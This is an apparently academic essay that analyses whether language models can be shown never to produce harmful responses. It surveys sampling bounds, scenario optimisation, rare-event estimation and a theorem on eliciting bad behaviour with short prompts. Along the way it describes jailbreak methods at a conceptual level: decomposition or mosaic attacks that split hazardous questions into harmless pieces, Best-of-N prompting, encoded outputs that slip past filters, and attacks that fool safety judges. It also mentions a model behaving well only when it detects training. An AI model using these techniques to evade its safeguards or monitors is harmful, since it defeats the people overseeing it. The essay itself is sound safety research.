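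For many requests, though, the right response does depend on the prompt, and small edits can change it. If someone asks how to open the lock on "my own front door" without a key, changing "my own" to "my neighbour's" makes a reasonable request suspicious. Translating the original prompt into Welsh changes nearly every word but keeps the same meaning. Images have a milder version of this problem, since moving a photo sideways by one pixel is hard to see but counts as a large change under the usual measures. A guarantee for all prompts within a few edits of a known one would therefore cover some that deserve a different response and miss most ways of making the same request.

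### An image contest with no limits

The closest parallel in the image literature is a contest that Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. The classifier had to tell birds from bicycles, and attackers could submit any picture, with full access to the classifier's code and weights. A new picture has no clean original to take its label from, so human judges had to label it. A picture counted only if all the judges agreed that it clearly showed a bird or clearly showed a bicycle. A single confident mistake on such a picture would defeat a classifier, and the first classifier to remain undefeated for 90 days would win the main prize.

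Classifiers could also abstain, even on every picture an attacker sent, but they had to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. This is close to training a language model to be helpful under a worst-case constraint, where the model refuses instead of abstaining.

The contest was easier in one way, because the judges threw out ambiguous pictures. A language model has to respond to ambiguous requests. A question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix could come from a worried parent or a poisoner, and a judge who sees only the prompt can't tell which.

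### Refusing is always available

A language model can respond safely to any single prompt by refusing, at least under the usual ways of scoring harm. An image classifier that can't abstain has no such fallback, because any fixed label, such as "cat", is wrong for pictures of anything else.

Rando and colleagues discuss the view that jailbreaks are an easier problem than adversarial images because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, such as instructions for making explosives, in every context. An image classifier must label guacamole as "guacamole" and must also never label a cat as "guacamole".

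The same dangerous knowledge can be expressed in many forms, so even defining what the model must never output is difficult. Some defences look for signs of harmful behaviour in the model's internal activity and try to suppress that behaviour whatever the prompt was. Similar methods once seemed able to detect adversarial images, but researchers then designed attacks that got past them.

This reply doesn't work against the model that always refuses, but it does work against any model people would want to use. A usable model must distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. That is a classification problem much like Brown and colleagues' contest, except that it includes the ambiguous cases.

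### Harm without an attacker

Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. The input needn't be special in any other way. The worst-case constraint doesn't depend on who wrote the prompt. Suppose someone asks for a strong bathroom cleaner and the model recommends a mixture that gives off toxic gas. If the model is likely enough to respond this way, g(x) exceeds τ and the constraint fails, even though nobody attacked the model.

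A model could therefore have no jailbreaks, in the ordinary sense of the word, and still violate the constraint. But a model that satisfies the constraint can't have jailbreaks, at least if the cost model is accurate, since a model with no violating prompts is safe from both attackers and accidents. Brown and colleagues saw this as an advantage of ruling out confident mistakes altogether. Real attackers may have no use for the prompt about the bathroom cleaner, but it still counts as a failure of robustness against an opponent who can send anything.

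Accidents and attacks can also need different defences. Training a model to recognise role-play and strange encodings won't help the person cleaning the bathroom. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* suggests that much unsafe behaviour occurs without any disguise in the prompt. Across eight open-weight systems, 11.08% of responses to plain hazardous requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% when the testers applied known jailbreak techniques to the same requests. Three of the eight were less safe on the plain requests, possibly because they had learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak.

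The plain requests were hazardous by design, so these figures don't measure how often innocent prompts lead to harm. The automated judges also tended to mark safe responses as unsafe, so both rates may be too high.

### When the cost model is wrong

In the classical image problem, a person labels the clean picture and the label carries over to the altered one. A harm constraint instead relies on a learned cost model to score responses to prompts that no person has looked at. Let h(x) be the real harm at prompt x and ĝ(x) the cost model's estimate of it. Developers want sup h(x) ≤ τ, but they can only train and test for sup ĝ(x) ≤ τ.

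Errors do more damage under a supremum than under an average, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in an average. A search for the highest ĝ(x) tends to select prompts where the cost model has overestimated the harm. Suppose an automated judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, and its errors are independent. A search through 10,000 harmless responses will find about ten false successes on average, and the chance of finding none is less than one in 20,000. Gilmer and colleagues connect adversarial examples in general with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful when people optimise for it.

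*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that this happens in practice. The researchers attacked four open models, collected human labels for more than 6,000 of the responses, and compared the labels with the verdicts of four automated judges. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. The problem was especially bad for Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. Much of the attack's apparent success came from the judge's mistakes.

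Judges probably do better than a coin flip in ordinary use. The researchers labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the easy cases where the model refused. But a search for the supremum also produces responses that some judge has flagged, so the coin-flip result is more relevant here than accuracy on a typical test set.

A person can check the prompts that a search finds and discard the false alarms. Missed harm is worse, because nobody has a reason to check a response that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has the same limitation. It didn't label responses that the first judge had passed as safe, because nearly all of them would have been refusals or irrelevant text, so its data can't show how many harmful responses that judge missed.

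Attackers can aim for these misses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites Li and colleagues (2025), who found that optimised attacks could make judges classify every harmful output as safe. An attacker without direct access to the output can do something similar by prompting the model to respond in an unusual style or in code. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) proved an extreme version of this in *LLM Censorship*. Suppose a model can encode its output in any reversible way and a filter has no information about which codes the user can read. Then any text might be an encoded version of something harmful, so the filter must block everything or allow everything. A cost model that also reads the prompt can do better, because its input includes the instruction to encode.

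The usual tests may not reveal these misses either. Rando and colleagues warn that a defence can score nearly perfectly if its output filter resembles the judge used to evaluate the defence, even if harmful responses get past both.

A limit on estimated harm does limit real harm under one condition. If the cost model never underestimates the harm of a response by more than e, then h(x) ≤ ĝ(x) + e at every prompt, so

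sup ĝ(x) ≤ τ implies sup h(x) ≤ τ + e.

However, "never" covers every prompt and every response the policy might give. That is another worst-case claim about a learned model, and average accuracy doesn't establish it. So the developer needs both the policy and the cost model to be adversarially robust.

### Harm spread over several prompts

The constraint limits harm at each prompt, where a prompt can include a whole conversation. But a person can hold several conversations and combine the answers, which Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. For example, each function in a malicious program may be ordinary code that many programmers ask for. Each response can then be within the limit, and a filter that checks one conversation at a time cannot take the others into account.

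Asking for harmful information in harmless pieces doesn't always help an attacker, because they need to know what to ask for and how to fit the answers together. For example, a model will supply every letter of the alphabet, but someone who could arrange the letters into dangerous instructions would already know the instructions.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, tested how much such an attacker could gain. They defined a model as secure if no prompt produces an impermissible output, which is the worst-case constraint with τ = 0. They had a small language model break a hazardous multiple-choice question into harmless-looking questions, ask a larger model those, and use the answers to answer the original question. A safety filter checked both the harmless-looking questions and the larger model's answers.

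They scored each attack by how much it raised the small model's confidence in the correct answer. If that confidence rises from p to q, the score is q log(q/p). Because of the factor q, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, although both are ninefold increases.

Splitting up the question scored 0.95 on average on biology questions with one of the two small models as attacker, while an automated jailbreak method called PAIR scored 0.43. Splitting also set off the filter less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15. The advantage was smaller in chemistry, and it wasn't statistically significant with the same attacker. The comparison also put PAIR at a disadvantage, because it had to get a clear answer to a question that the filter considered unsafe. Multiple-choice questions are only a rough substitute for real misuse, but the experiment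 shows that useful information can get out through answers that a filter accepts.

The obvious fix is to apply the constraint to sets of prompts. Glukhov, Han and colleagues take the supremum over every set of k prompts, and limit how much an attacker can learn about a forbidden topic from the combined answers. They prove that if each answer leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between them. That term can be large when, for example, one answer is an encrypted message and another is the key, since each may be useless alone but together they reveal the message. The term is zero when the answers are independent given what the attacker already knows.

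So limits on single prompts can add up to a limit on the total, provided that they measure leaked information rather than whether each response looks harmful. But these limits make the model less useful. One defence that Glukhov, Han and colleagues analyse gives the real answer with some probability and otherwise returns a safe but useless one, such as an empty string. Suppose the worst single prompt would leak 1 unit, and the developer wants to allow at most 0.5 units over 20 independent answers. Each answer may then leak 0.025 units, so the model can give its real answer only 2.5% of the time. Harmless users would also get a useless answer the other 97.5% of the time.

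Monitoring several conversations together can catch as many attacks with fewer false alarms. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tests a monitor that compares new requests with related earlier ones. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 85% of attack campaigns while wrongly flagging 4.3% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that checked each conversation separately wrongly flagged 9.0% at the same catch rate. Monitoring conversations together depends on knowing which requests belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that it's impossible to tell from the record of requests alone whether one person is combining the answers, although a defence is possible if the service can reliably group requests by user.

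### The version that survives

"Exactly" is right if the claim is about estimated harm at a single prompt, or over sets of k prompts if the constraint covers those sets. But people may still be able to use the model to do harm when the constraint holds, because the cost model may miss a harmful response and people can combine harmless ones.

These gaps don't make the constraint easier to satisfy. A developer who claims to have met it is still claiming, at least, that no jailbreak causes harm the cost model would detect.

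## Can testing sampled prompts verify the constraint?

The usual way to check a model before release is to run it on many prompts and count the harmful responses. If the tester draws those prompts at random from D, a clean result puts a firm limit on how often prompts from D produce harmful responses. But however many prompts the tester draws, the result doesn't bound g(x) at the worst prompt in X.

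### What N clean tests show

Let p be the violation rate, which is the probability that a prompt drawn from D has g(x) > τ. Suppose for now that the tester can measure g(x) exactly. They draw N prompts independently, and none violates the limit. Each draw had probability 1 − p of being clean, so the probability of N clean draws was (1 − p)^N. If p is large, that probability is tiny and the clean result would have been a remarkable fluke. The largest p for which it is still at least 5% solves

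(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. The exact expression is the zero-failure case of the Clopper-Pearson bound, which also covers tests that find violations. For k violations, the bound is the largest p that gives k or fewer violations at least a 5% chance. A single violation raises the bound from about 3/N to about 4.7/N.

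"With 95% confidence" means that testers who follow this procedure will set the bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% only increases the 3 to 13.8.

A million clean prompts therefore bound the violation rate at 3 in a million. That still allows 3,000 violating prompts in a billion from the same source. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people send language models billions of queries a day. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes 3 billion clean prompts.

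Let g(x) be the probability that prompt x gets a harmful response. In practice, testers can't measure g(x) exactly, and they often draw only one response per prompt. The chance that a random prompt gets a harmful response is the average of g over D, so N clean responses show with 95% confidence that this average is at most 3/N. Sampling can therefore verify the expectation constraint, which limits this average. Markov's inequality then bounds the violation rate by 3/(Nτ). At τ = 0.05 this bound is 60/N, so a million clean responses still allow up to 60 violating prompts per million.

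One harmless response to a prompt x reveals little about g(x). Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Many of those requests may still comply with a 5% limit, since one harmful answer in 10,000 is far below it, but a single refusal to each isn't enough to tell which ones do.

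The 3/N bound also requires a fixed model and fresh prompts. If developers retrain the model on the failures and rerun the same test, passing with no failures no longer supports the bound.

### Two models that pass the same test

Suppose a model meets the worst-case constraint, and let S be any finite set of test prompts and x* a prompt outside S. We can define an altered model that has the same response distribution as the original on every prompt except x*, where it always gives a harmful answer.

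The two models behave identically on S, so a rule based only on a model's responses to S must give both the same verdict, no matter how many responses the tester draws. The rule therefore either wrongly passes the altered model, for which sup g(x) = 1, or wrongly rejects the safe model, which has no jailbreak.

This argument doesn't contradict the 3/N bound, which limits the violation rate over prompts drawn from D. If D gives x* a probability of one in a billion, the altered model's violation rate is one in a billion, well below the bound of three in a million from a million clean tests.

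A tester might hope that random sampling would eventually include x*. If D gives x* probability q, then N draws include it with probability at most Nq, and q can be extremely small. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are

100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000

prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens. Their probabilities add up to at most one, so at least one of them has probability 10^(−5,000) or less. If the altered model fails on that prompt, a million draws find it with probability at most 10^(−4,994). This holds for every D the tester might choose. Testing a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^27.

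The altered model is contrived, since ordinary training doesn't plant one harmful answer at one arbitrary string. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) discusses a less artificial possibility, a model that detects from clues whether it is still in training and behaves well only when it is. But to dismiss even the contrived model, a tester has to rely on some fact about how the model works, because the original and altered models give the same responses to S.

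### Almost every prompt under D

Assif, Chatterjee and Banavar (2019), in *Scenario approach for minmax optimization with emphasis on the nonconvex case*, study what random sampling can reveal about worst cases in general. They warn about distributions with "holes", regions that the sampling never reaches. If D is the list of prompts that users sent last year, nearly all of X is a hole. As the sample grows, the largest g(x) in it approaches the essential supremum, the smallest number z such that g(x) ≤ z with probability one under D. A violating prompt in a hole raises the ordinary supremum but doesn't change the essential supremum.

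Assif and colleagues show that the two quantities are equal if the distribution gives some probability to every region and the function is lower semicontinuous, which means that if it is high at one point, it can't be much lower at points close enough to it. For strings, a positive probability on every prompt is enough, but the sample reaches the supremum only in the limit of infinitely many draws. A tester needs about 3/q draws for a 95% chance of drawing a particular prompt with probability q, so a distribution that covers all of X makes the task possible, but it still takes 10^5,000 tests.

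The violation rate can shrink towards zero even though the worst-case constraint fails every time. Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013), in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*, give an example with the same form as the θ ≤ x problem from *Everywhere Learning*, whose correct answer is θ = 0. With N uniformly distributed samples, the learner's θ breaks only about 1/N of the constraints, in line with the statistical bound. But θ is above zero with probability one, so it is infeasible at every sample size. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues prove that this infeasibility holds for every distribution that gives no single point positive probability.

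### Scenario optimisation

Control engineers have studied how sampled constraints relate to worst-case ones since the mid-2000s, when Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed scenario optimisation. A controller that must work under every possible disturbance has to satisfy one constraint per disturbance, and there are usually infinitely many. In scenario optimisation, the engineer draws N disturbances at random and finds the best design that satisfies those N constraints.

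Campi and Simone Garatti later proved how good that design is, in a theorem that Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues build on. Suppose the problem is convex, which roughly means that mixing two acceptable designs always gives another acceptable one, and that the design has n adjustable numbers. Then the probability that the sampled solution violates more than a fraction ε of all constraints is at most

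Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i), summing over i from 0 to n − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. With n = 1 the sum is just (1 − ε)^N, the formula behind the rule of three. With n = 2 the 95% bound is 4.7/N, the same as for a fixed model that failed one test.

The bound weakens as n grows because the optimiser pushes the design up against the sampled constraints, so they are no longer a fair test of it. According to *Probabilistic guarantees on the objective value for the scenario approach* (2022), the bound can't be improved for one class of convex problems. It holds whatever the shape of the distribution, as *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) emphasises, but the draws must be independent.

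A sufficient sample size for confidence 1 − β is

N = (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + n).

For a model with 8 billion weights and a violation rate of one in a million, this comes to 1.6 × 10^16 prompts. Even that figure assumes a convex problem, and training a neural network is non-convex. For non-convex problems, *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) explains that the guarantee depends on the size of the smallest set of sampled constraints that would give the same solution. Engineers learn that size only after solving the problem, so they can't choose a sufficient N in advance.

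Developers can avoid this difficulty by testing the finished model on fresh prompts. Because the model is then fixed, the number of weights no longer matters and the bound is 3/N again. That bound still limits only the violation rate. *Probabilistic guarantees on the objective value for the scenario approach* makes the corresponding point for optimisation, where the sampling theorem alone doesn't bound the value of the worst-case problem. To bound that value, the paper also assumes that the constraint can't change too sharply between similar cases.

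### What smoothness would buy

Suppose that there is some measure of distance between prompts, and that g changes by at most L per unit of distance:

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L · distance(x, x′).

Suppose too that the tester has a covering set, a finite set of prompts such that every prompt in X is within distance r of one of them. If g is at most M on the covering set, then any prompt x has a tested neighbour with harm at most M, and so

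g(x) ≤ M + Lr for every x in X.

This is a worst-case guarantee that doesn't depend on a distribution or a confidence level. The limit on how fast g can change also rules out the altered model, which jumps from no harm to certain harm at one isolated string.

The smallest possible size of a covering set, called the covering number, is too large for testing to be practical. For prompts of 1,000 tokens, let the distance between two prompts be the number of positions where their tokens differ. About 10^73 prompts lie within 10 changes of any given prompt, so covering all 10^5,000 possible prompts would take more than 10^4,900 tests. Allowing 500 changes, half the prompt, would still require more than 10^2,200. Even if every tested prompt had zero harm, using this wider radius with τ = 0.05 would also require the tester to know that changing one token never changes g by more than 0.0001.

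A distance based on meaning might require far fewer tests, because a huge number of strings are gibberish or paraphrases of one another, but g isn't smooth under such a distance. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, with no attempt at a jailbreak, and found that paraphrasing could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response was about one in a million, but it rose to 0.19 for the most harmful paraphrase. A smoothness limit that allows such jumps between paraphrases is too loose to be useful.

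Random prompts can replace a constructed covering set if D covers the whole prompt space. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues prove a result of this kind, and the idea applies directly here. Suppose that D gives probability at least m(r) to the prompts within distance r of any given prompt. If some prompt had harm above τ + Lr, then by smoothness every prompt within r of it would have harm above τ, and the violation rate would be at least m(r). If N > 3/m(r) sampled prompts show no violations, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that no prompt has harm above τ + Lr.

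Unfortunately, m(r) falls very fast as the number of dimensions rises. Take inputs spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, and let the distance between two points be their largest difference in any coordinate. Near a corner, the region within distance r has volume r^n in n dimensions. A million clean tests can therefore support a guarantee only for r above (3/1,000,000)^(1/n):

| Dimensions | Smallest usable r after a million clean tests |
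|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 |
| 2 | 0.0017 |
| 20 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.78 |
| 4,096 | 0.997 |

In 20 dimensions, each test already has to cover inputs more than half the cube's width away. Many language models represent each token with thousands of numbers, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens has millions of dimensions.

Assif and colleagues measured the effect on a small problem with a known solution. The designer picks a number x between 0 and 1, and an opponent picks a point in an n-dimensional cube with sides running from −1 to 1. If s is the largest absolute value among the point's coordinates, the designer's loss is xs − s². The designer's best choice is x = 0, the opponent's best reply is the centre of the cube, and the worst-case loss is zero. With a million random points in 20 dimensions, the sampled problem's answer was off by 0.25, or 12.5% of the range of possible losses. In 50 dimensions the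 error was about 0.5, or 25%.

A random point lies near the centre only if all its coordinates are small. In 20 dimensions, the chance that every coordinate is below 0.5 in size is 0.5^20, or about one in a million, so the most central of a million points has s of about 0.5 and s² of about 0.25. This problem is convex and has a single adjustable number, so Campi and Garatti's theorem applies in full. The estimated worst case is badly wrong, even though, with 95% confidence, the sampled solution's cost exceeds it on at most 3 points in a million.

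Assif and colleagues also prove a bound for many non-convex problems. The number of samples it requires is inversely proportional to the probability of drawing a nearly worst case. If that probability can get arbitrarily close to zero as the design varies, the sampled answer never converges to the right one.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Plain sampling records each test only as a pass or a fail, which discards information about how close the model came to failing. A model that refuses a request with probability 0.999999 and one that refuses with probability 0.9 may both pass, although the second was much more likely to fail. Several methods use such near misses, or the model's internal workings, to estimate the probability of failures that no test has yet produced.

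In 2024, Wu and Hilton studied the basic problem in transformers of one, two and four layers, which were tiny even then. They used eight exactly specified input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or random English words, with each token chosen independently. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top prediction. They ran 2^32 inputs, about 4.3 billion, to find tokens for which this happened with probability between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5). They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, so few that plain sampling would usually miss the event entirely.

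One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under D, each time it triggers the event counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The other approach, activation extrapolation, uses the model's internal numbers, or activations. Its main version splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. This works well only if the two parts are close to independent. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

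Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and inputs and found that the ranking of methods depends on how errors are scored. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no successful input and estimated the probability as exactly zero. The scoring rule in the 2024 comparison is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton had first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't have.

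Parulekar and Liu proposed a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also introduced a method that breaks a rare event into stages, so that a one-in-a-billion event might become nine successive one-in-ten events. When both kinds of error counted about equally, their method beat the synthetic-sample method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the synthetic-sample method did better because it tends to overestimate. A safety team might reasonably prefer that bias, but the size of the errors is hard to check. At a true probability of 10^(−9), the 4.3 billion reference runs contain only about four successes, so the "true" value itself has a relative error of about 48%.

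In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how the worst prompt in a sample gets worse as the sample grows, using much larger models. For each query, they estimated the probability of a given harmful behaviour, which is g(x) for that behaviour. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for the largest of these probabilities, −ln Q(n) should fall as a power of n, where Q(n) is the value that only one query in n exceeds.

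For example, suppose Q(100) is e^(−8), or about 0.0003, and Q(1,000) is e^(−4), or about 0.02. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in queries. If that pattern continues, Q(10,000) is e^(−2), or about 0.14, and Q(100,000) is e^(−1), or about 0.37. In that case, even if no prompt in a test of 1,000 queries had more than a 2% chance of producing harm, a deployment of 100,000 queries would be expected to include one that produces harm more than a third of the time.

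Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten highest values in each test set. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest value among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. In most of the experiments, the harmful behaviour was producing one specific sentence, because calculating its probability takes little computation.

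The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true worst value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been off by much more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It underestimated the worst value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. In a smaller test that counted actual responses containing a key piece of dangerous information, the average error was a factor of only about 1.5.

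These forecasts are useful, and much better than assuming that a model with no failures in testing will have none in deployment. But a 95% confidence bound should be too low at most 5% of the time, and these were too low about a third of the time.

The expensive step is estimating g(x) when it is small. Angell and colleagues do it by importance sampling over responses. They build an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations that makes refusal less likely, sample from that version, and reweight each response by how likely the original model was to give it. On the harmful requests described above, this matched estimates from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. (Proving a bound on g(x) for one prompt is a separate problem.)

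They then use the estimates to predict the worst of n future queries. If p is the violation rate, the chance that at least one of them violates the limit is

1 − (1 − p)^n,

which is the rule-of-three calculation run forwards. In the earlier three-prompt example, prompt C had probability 0.0001 under D, so 10,000 ordinary prompts include it with probability 63%. Angell and colleagues tested the idea on their 7,725 paraphrases, using a random 30% to predict the worst case in the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. It was a fairly gentle test, because the random split put paraphrases of the same requests on both sides and the second group was little more than twice as large as the first.

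### When the prompts come from somewhere else

All four methods require knowing where future prompts will come from. Wu and Hilton require an exact specification of the input distribution, and Parulekar and Liu use the same specifications. The formula for n future queries assumes each is drawn independently from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test and deployment queries share one distribution. They acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, a case their experiments don't cover.

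Some departure from D is tolerable. Suppose future prompts come from a distribution ν that makes no prompt more than K times as likely as D does. The violation rate under ν is then at most K times the rate under D, so N clean tests bound it at 3K/N. With a million tests and K = 100, the bound is 3 in 10,000. This may be adequate for new customers whose habits differ somewhat from existing customers', and the developer can always collect new prompts and test again.

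An attacker who has found a violating prompt x* sends it every time, so K is 1/D(x*) and the bound becomes 3/(N · D(x*)). The bound is informative only if it is below one, which requires D(x*) > 3/N. But a prompt that common would have appeared in the test sample with at least 95% probability. For any rarer prompt, the bound is at least one, so it does not rule out the attacker succeeding every time.

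Wu and Hilton suggest avoiding this problem by choosing a D broad enough to give some probability to any input the model might meet in deployment, then estimating the probability of a catastrophic output under D. K is then finite for every attacker. But if D is uniform over 1,000-token prompts, K can be as large as 10^5,000, and the estimate would have to be precise enough to distinguish a violation rate of zero from one of 10^(−5,000). Wu and Hilton, and Parulekar and Liu, used a benchmark that stops at 10^(−9).

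Probabilities that small can in principle be estimated. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of the probability of getting it, 2^(−256). Because that estimate assumes the output is random, it would stay the same if someone altered the model to produce the chosen code on one more prompt.

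## Must a violating prompt exist?

Random testing can't rule out a violating prompt, but one need not exist. A model that always refuses has none, so no theorem can prove that every model has a jailbreak. Theorems that predict jailbreaks have to assume something about the model, and they apply to real models only if those models fit the assumption.

### A model in two parts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved such a theorem for models that mix good and bad behaviour. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence it writes. They treat the model as a mixture of two text generators:

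P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability that the model assigns to a whole text, including the prompt. It has an ill-behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊, and α is the weight on P₋ before any prompt. One can think of P₋ as the model's imitation of the nastier sources in its training data.

The theorem requires two things of P₋. First, its average score must be at most γ, a negative number, after every prompt. Second, it must be possible to tell P₋ from P₊. On text typical of P₋, each new sentence must be more probable under P₋ than under P₊, and the logarithm of that ratio must average more than β. (This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are.)

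If both conditions hold and α is above zero, then for any ε > 0 there is a prompt of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The logarithms are natural. The term log 1/α is the evidence needed to overcome the small starting weight on P₋, log 1/ε is the extra needed to bring the model's behaviour within ε of P₋'s, and log 4 is a constant from the proof. Dividing by β converts evidence into sentences. A sentence supplies β only on average, but some text must do at least as well as the average, and the theorem needs only one.

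### Why a few sentences are enough

The reason is Bayes' rule. In a mixture, the probability of the next sentence depends on which part is more likely to have produced the text so far. After a prompt s, the odds on P₋ are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

For the behaviours they tested on the Llama family of open models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With values of 30 and 20, P₋ starts with odds of about one in ten trillion, and each sentence typical of it multiplies those odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million. The odds are 22,000 to 1 against P₋ after one sentence and 22,000 to 1 in its favour after two.

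The worst-case constraint can fail before P₋ dominates. If P₋ always responds harmfully, g(x) is at least the weight on P₋ after prompt x, so with a limit of τ = 0.05, the constraint fails once that weight exceeds 5%. The table gives the prompt lengths for both events, with ε = 0.1 in the theorem's bound.

| log 1/α | β | Sentences in the theorem's bound | Sentences until P₋ has 5% of the weight |
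|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 18 | 20 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 5 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| 18 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.0 |

Making bad behaviour rarer helps little, because the length depends on the logarithm of α. Reducing α by a factor of a million adds 13.8/β sentences, which is between 0.7 and 2.8 for these values of β.

### The check on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues compared the theory with Llama 2 13B, a chat model trained with RLHF. Nobody knows how to extract P₋ and P₊ from a real model, so they used stand-ins. They fine-tuned copies of the model to show the bad side of a behaviour and used the ordinary chat model for the good side. The behaviours they tested, agreeableness and hostility to immigration, are very different from helping with weapons.

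For agreeableness, the chat model and the ill-behaved copy differed by about 20 per sentence, which sets the top of the range for β. The researchers then compared the chat model with a second, differently trained copy. As prompts grew longer, the chat model's distribution moved towards this copy's, and its share of well-behaved responses fell. A line fitted to the first few points put the turning point, log(1/α)/β, at three sentences, close to where the behaviour changed.

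So a short prompt could reverse this model's behaviour, roughly as the theory predicts, but this doesn't show that the model is a mixture. Any two models differ by some amount, and estimating α from that difference assumes that one contains the other as a component.

A stricter test uses the fact that if P₋ is a component of P with weight α, then P(s) ≥ αP₋(s) for every text s, so the log of P₋(s)/P(s) can never exceed log 1/α, however long the text. With log 1/α = 30, a difference of 20 per sentence would reach that limit after a sentence and a half. The difference between the chat model and the first copy persisted as the text grew, so that copy can't be a component with anything like that weight. (Wolf and colleagues picked it for the first measurement because the chat model resisted it.) The second copy is more consistent with a mixture, since its difference from the chat model shrank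 towards zero.

They also found that β was about five times smaller for the pretrained model, before RLHF. They therefore conjecture that RLHF might make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, which would shorten the prompts needed to elicit the bad behaviour.

### A small probability is not a component

The theorem requires more than a nonzero probability of a behaviour to guarantee that a prompt can bring it out. If a nonzero probability were enough, every model would have a jailbreak, since plain sampling gives every string some probability.

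Suppose a model writes a harmful sentence with probability one in a million, whatever text came before. For one-sentence responses, g(x) is 10⁻⁶ at every prompt, so no prompt violates a limit of 0.05. If this model contained a P₋ that always writes harmful sentences, n harmful sentences in a row would have probability at least α. Their actual probability is 10^(−6n), which falls below any positive α once n is large enough, so α must be zero.

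The key assumption, then, is that the model treats bad text as evidence that more bad text is coming. Language models do this to a considerable extent because they learn to continue a text the way it began, so the theorem's account is plausible.

Wolf and colleagues show that P₋ can still take over if the evidence per sentence shrinks, provided that the total grows without limit. For instance, if the total after n sentences is β√n, the prompt in the table needs about 19 sentences instead of 4.3. But if the total levels off well below log 1/α, P₋ never takes over.

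Requiring P₋ to misbehave after every prompt is also a strong assumption. If we split a model in two on paper by sorting its training sources into good and bad, a part built from hostile forum posts would presumably still respond politely to some prompts. The proof uses this assumption only at the prompt it selects, so it would be enough for P₋ to misbehave at that prompt.

### Do real models behave like mixtures?

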